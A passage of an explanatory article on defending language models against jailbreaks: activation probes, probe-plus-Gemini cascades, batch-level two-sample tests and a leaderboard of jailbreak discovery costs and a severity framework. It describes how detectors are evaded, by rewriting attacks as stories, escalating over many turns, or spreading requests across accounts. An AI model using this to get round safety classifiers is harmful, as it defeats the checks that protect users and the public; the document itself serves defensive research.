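| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the resources. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, produced another design that was trained only on short prompts and did about as well as the ten-token windows.

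Long conversations remained harder to classify than long documents. When attackers started with innocent questions and became openly malicious over several turns, the selected probe missed 26% of the attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

### Rewritten attacks

The last column of the table comes from a test that Kramár and colleagues call adaptive red teaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each plainly worded attack as part of a story, and another program checked that the model's response was still harmful. The selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%, so the change that fixed long prompts did little for rewritten ones. The attacker model made only one attempt per request and got no feedback from the detector. The researchers had first built a more complex attack that used several rounds of feedback, but it wasn't significantly better.

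Published jailbreaks were much easier to detect. The selected probe missed only 2.4% of harmful requests that contained a published jailbreak, a smaller share than it missed when the same kind of request appeared alone. The added text probably made these requests easier to recognize. A defender who tested only on published jailbreaks would conclude that the probe needed little more work.

Some probes missed far fewer rewritten attacks, but they flagged more harmless prompts than any operator would accept. One version of MultiMax missed only 3.9% of the attacks and flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

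They rank detectors by a combined error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0%, and the average of all tokens 6.2%. They write that one of the probes outperformed every language model, but in the published figures Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than every probe. The probes' real advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

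### Letting the probe decide the clear cases

Google's cascade uses two thresholds for the probe's score. It treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those that score above the upper one as attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the prompts in between. In the museum example, the probe alone would reject a blunt demand for the treasure's location, while Gemini would check the message from the man who says he has to dust the treasure.

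A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking is uncertain, but the cost saving is too large to be due to chance.

Unlike Anthropic's probe, Google's can block a prompt by itself. This saves money on obvious attacks, but nothing corrects the probe when it confidently flags a harmless prompt. Both cascades can also miss a rewritten attack, because a prompt that scores low enough never reaches the language model.

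According to Kramár and colleagues, this work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. OpenAI is developing activation classifiers too. Kumari reports that they can interrupt an answer and stop the model from using outside tools.

### Examining many requests together

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that automated attacks that query a system repeatedly have since got past even the strongest detectors that judge one request at a time. But these attacks leave a pattern across requests. If somebody sends the museum's chatbot 500 slightly different messages about dusting the treasure, each may look innocent, but the museum could notice the unusual number of messages about dusting.

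A two-sample test compares a batch of recent requests with a reference collection and estimates whether both could have come from the same source. The ICML method compares the model's activations on the two sets of requests. It needs attack-free reference traffic but doesn't need examples of attacks.

The main difficulty is dilution. Take a single feature whose average is d standard deviations higher on attacks than on harmless requests. If a batch of n requests contains a share p of attacks, the batch average rises by about p × d. Random variation in that average is about 1/√n, so the expected strength of the signal is

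p × d × √n.

Suppose the operator raises an alarm when the signal exceeds 3, which happens by chance in about one in 740 harmless batches. With d = 3 and one attack per hundred requests, a batch needs 10,000 requests to have an even chance of raising the alarm. With one attack per 10,000 requests, it needs 100 million, so attacks 100 times rarer require a batch 10,000 times as large. An operator can concentrate the signal by testing each account separately, but attackers can spread their requests over many accounts.

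The operator also doesn't know in advance which feature a new attack will shift. An adaptive test searches for the features that best separate the batch from the reference, and a search through 10,000 features would turn up about 13 chance differences above the threshold of 3. A permutation test is a standard way to correct for this:

1. Search for the features that best separate the batch from the reference, and record the score.
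2. Mix the two sets, split them at random into groups of the original sizes, and repeat the whole search.
3. Do this 999 times.
4. Raise the alarm only if the original score is among the ten highest of all 1,000.

If the batch and the reference come from the same source, the test raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time, however many features the search includes. But it responds to any change in traffic. If a school class visits the museum and 30 children ask about dinosaurs, the batch differs from the reference although nobody has done anything wrong. An operator needs to know what changed, and the ICML method helps by also outputting the features that distinguish the batch from the reference.

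On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the method detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features it found divided the jailbreaks into two groups, those that wrap a request in elaborate text and those that ask directly. The two groups lay in almost unrelated directions in the model's activations. This agrees with Kirch and colleagues' finding that different jailbreaks work through different internal features, and it counts against detectors that measure a single refusal direction.

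Batch testing can't replace checks on single requests. It raises an alarm only after the model has answered many of the requests in the batch, and someone who reuses a finished jailbreak may need to send very few. Batch testing is better suited to catching attackers who are still searching for a jailbreak that works.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

If every detector has some weakness, a useful measure of its strength is how much an attacker has to spend to find one. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced this cost for four commercial models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts helped to design, and ran every attack against each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful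 requests in a field.

Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the price for those two is above $14,200. These figures cover all of each company's safeguards, including the model's own refusals, so they don't show how much the classifiers contributed. Resisting this search is also only a minimum standard, because the attacks were public and the search didn't adapt to a particular company's detector. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, another security company, later found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

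A price alone doesn't show how much damage a jailbreak can do. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale in the summer of 2026. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar scale called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores each one from 0 to 3 on four components, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware) describes as follows.

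| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | As capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
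| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds their scores to give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the result. Without these limits, a jailbreak that removes every safeguard but requires an expert and a lot of money could score 6, the same as a well-known jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability.

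The standard for capability gain rises as public tools improve, so a jailbreak that scores 3 today may score 0 in a few years even if neither the jailbreak nor the detector changes. Version 1.0 is a draft. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

The score for ease of discovery can change much faster. An attacker might spend $20,000 to find a jailbreak, which would score 0, and then post it online, which would raise the score to 3. A high cost of discovery therefore helps protect a service only until someone shares the jailbreak or the developer learns of it and blocks it.
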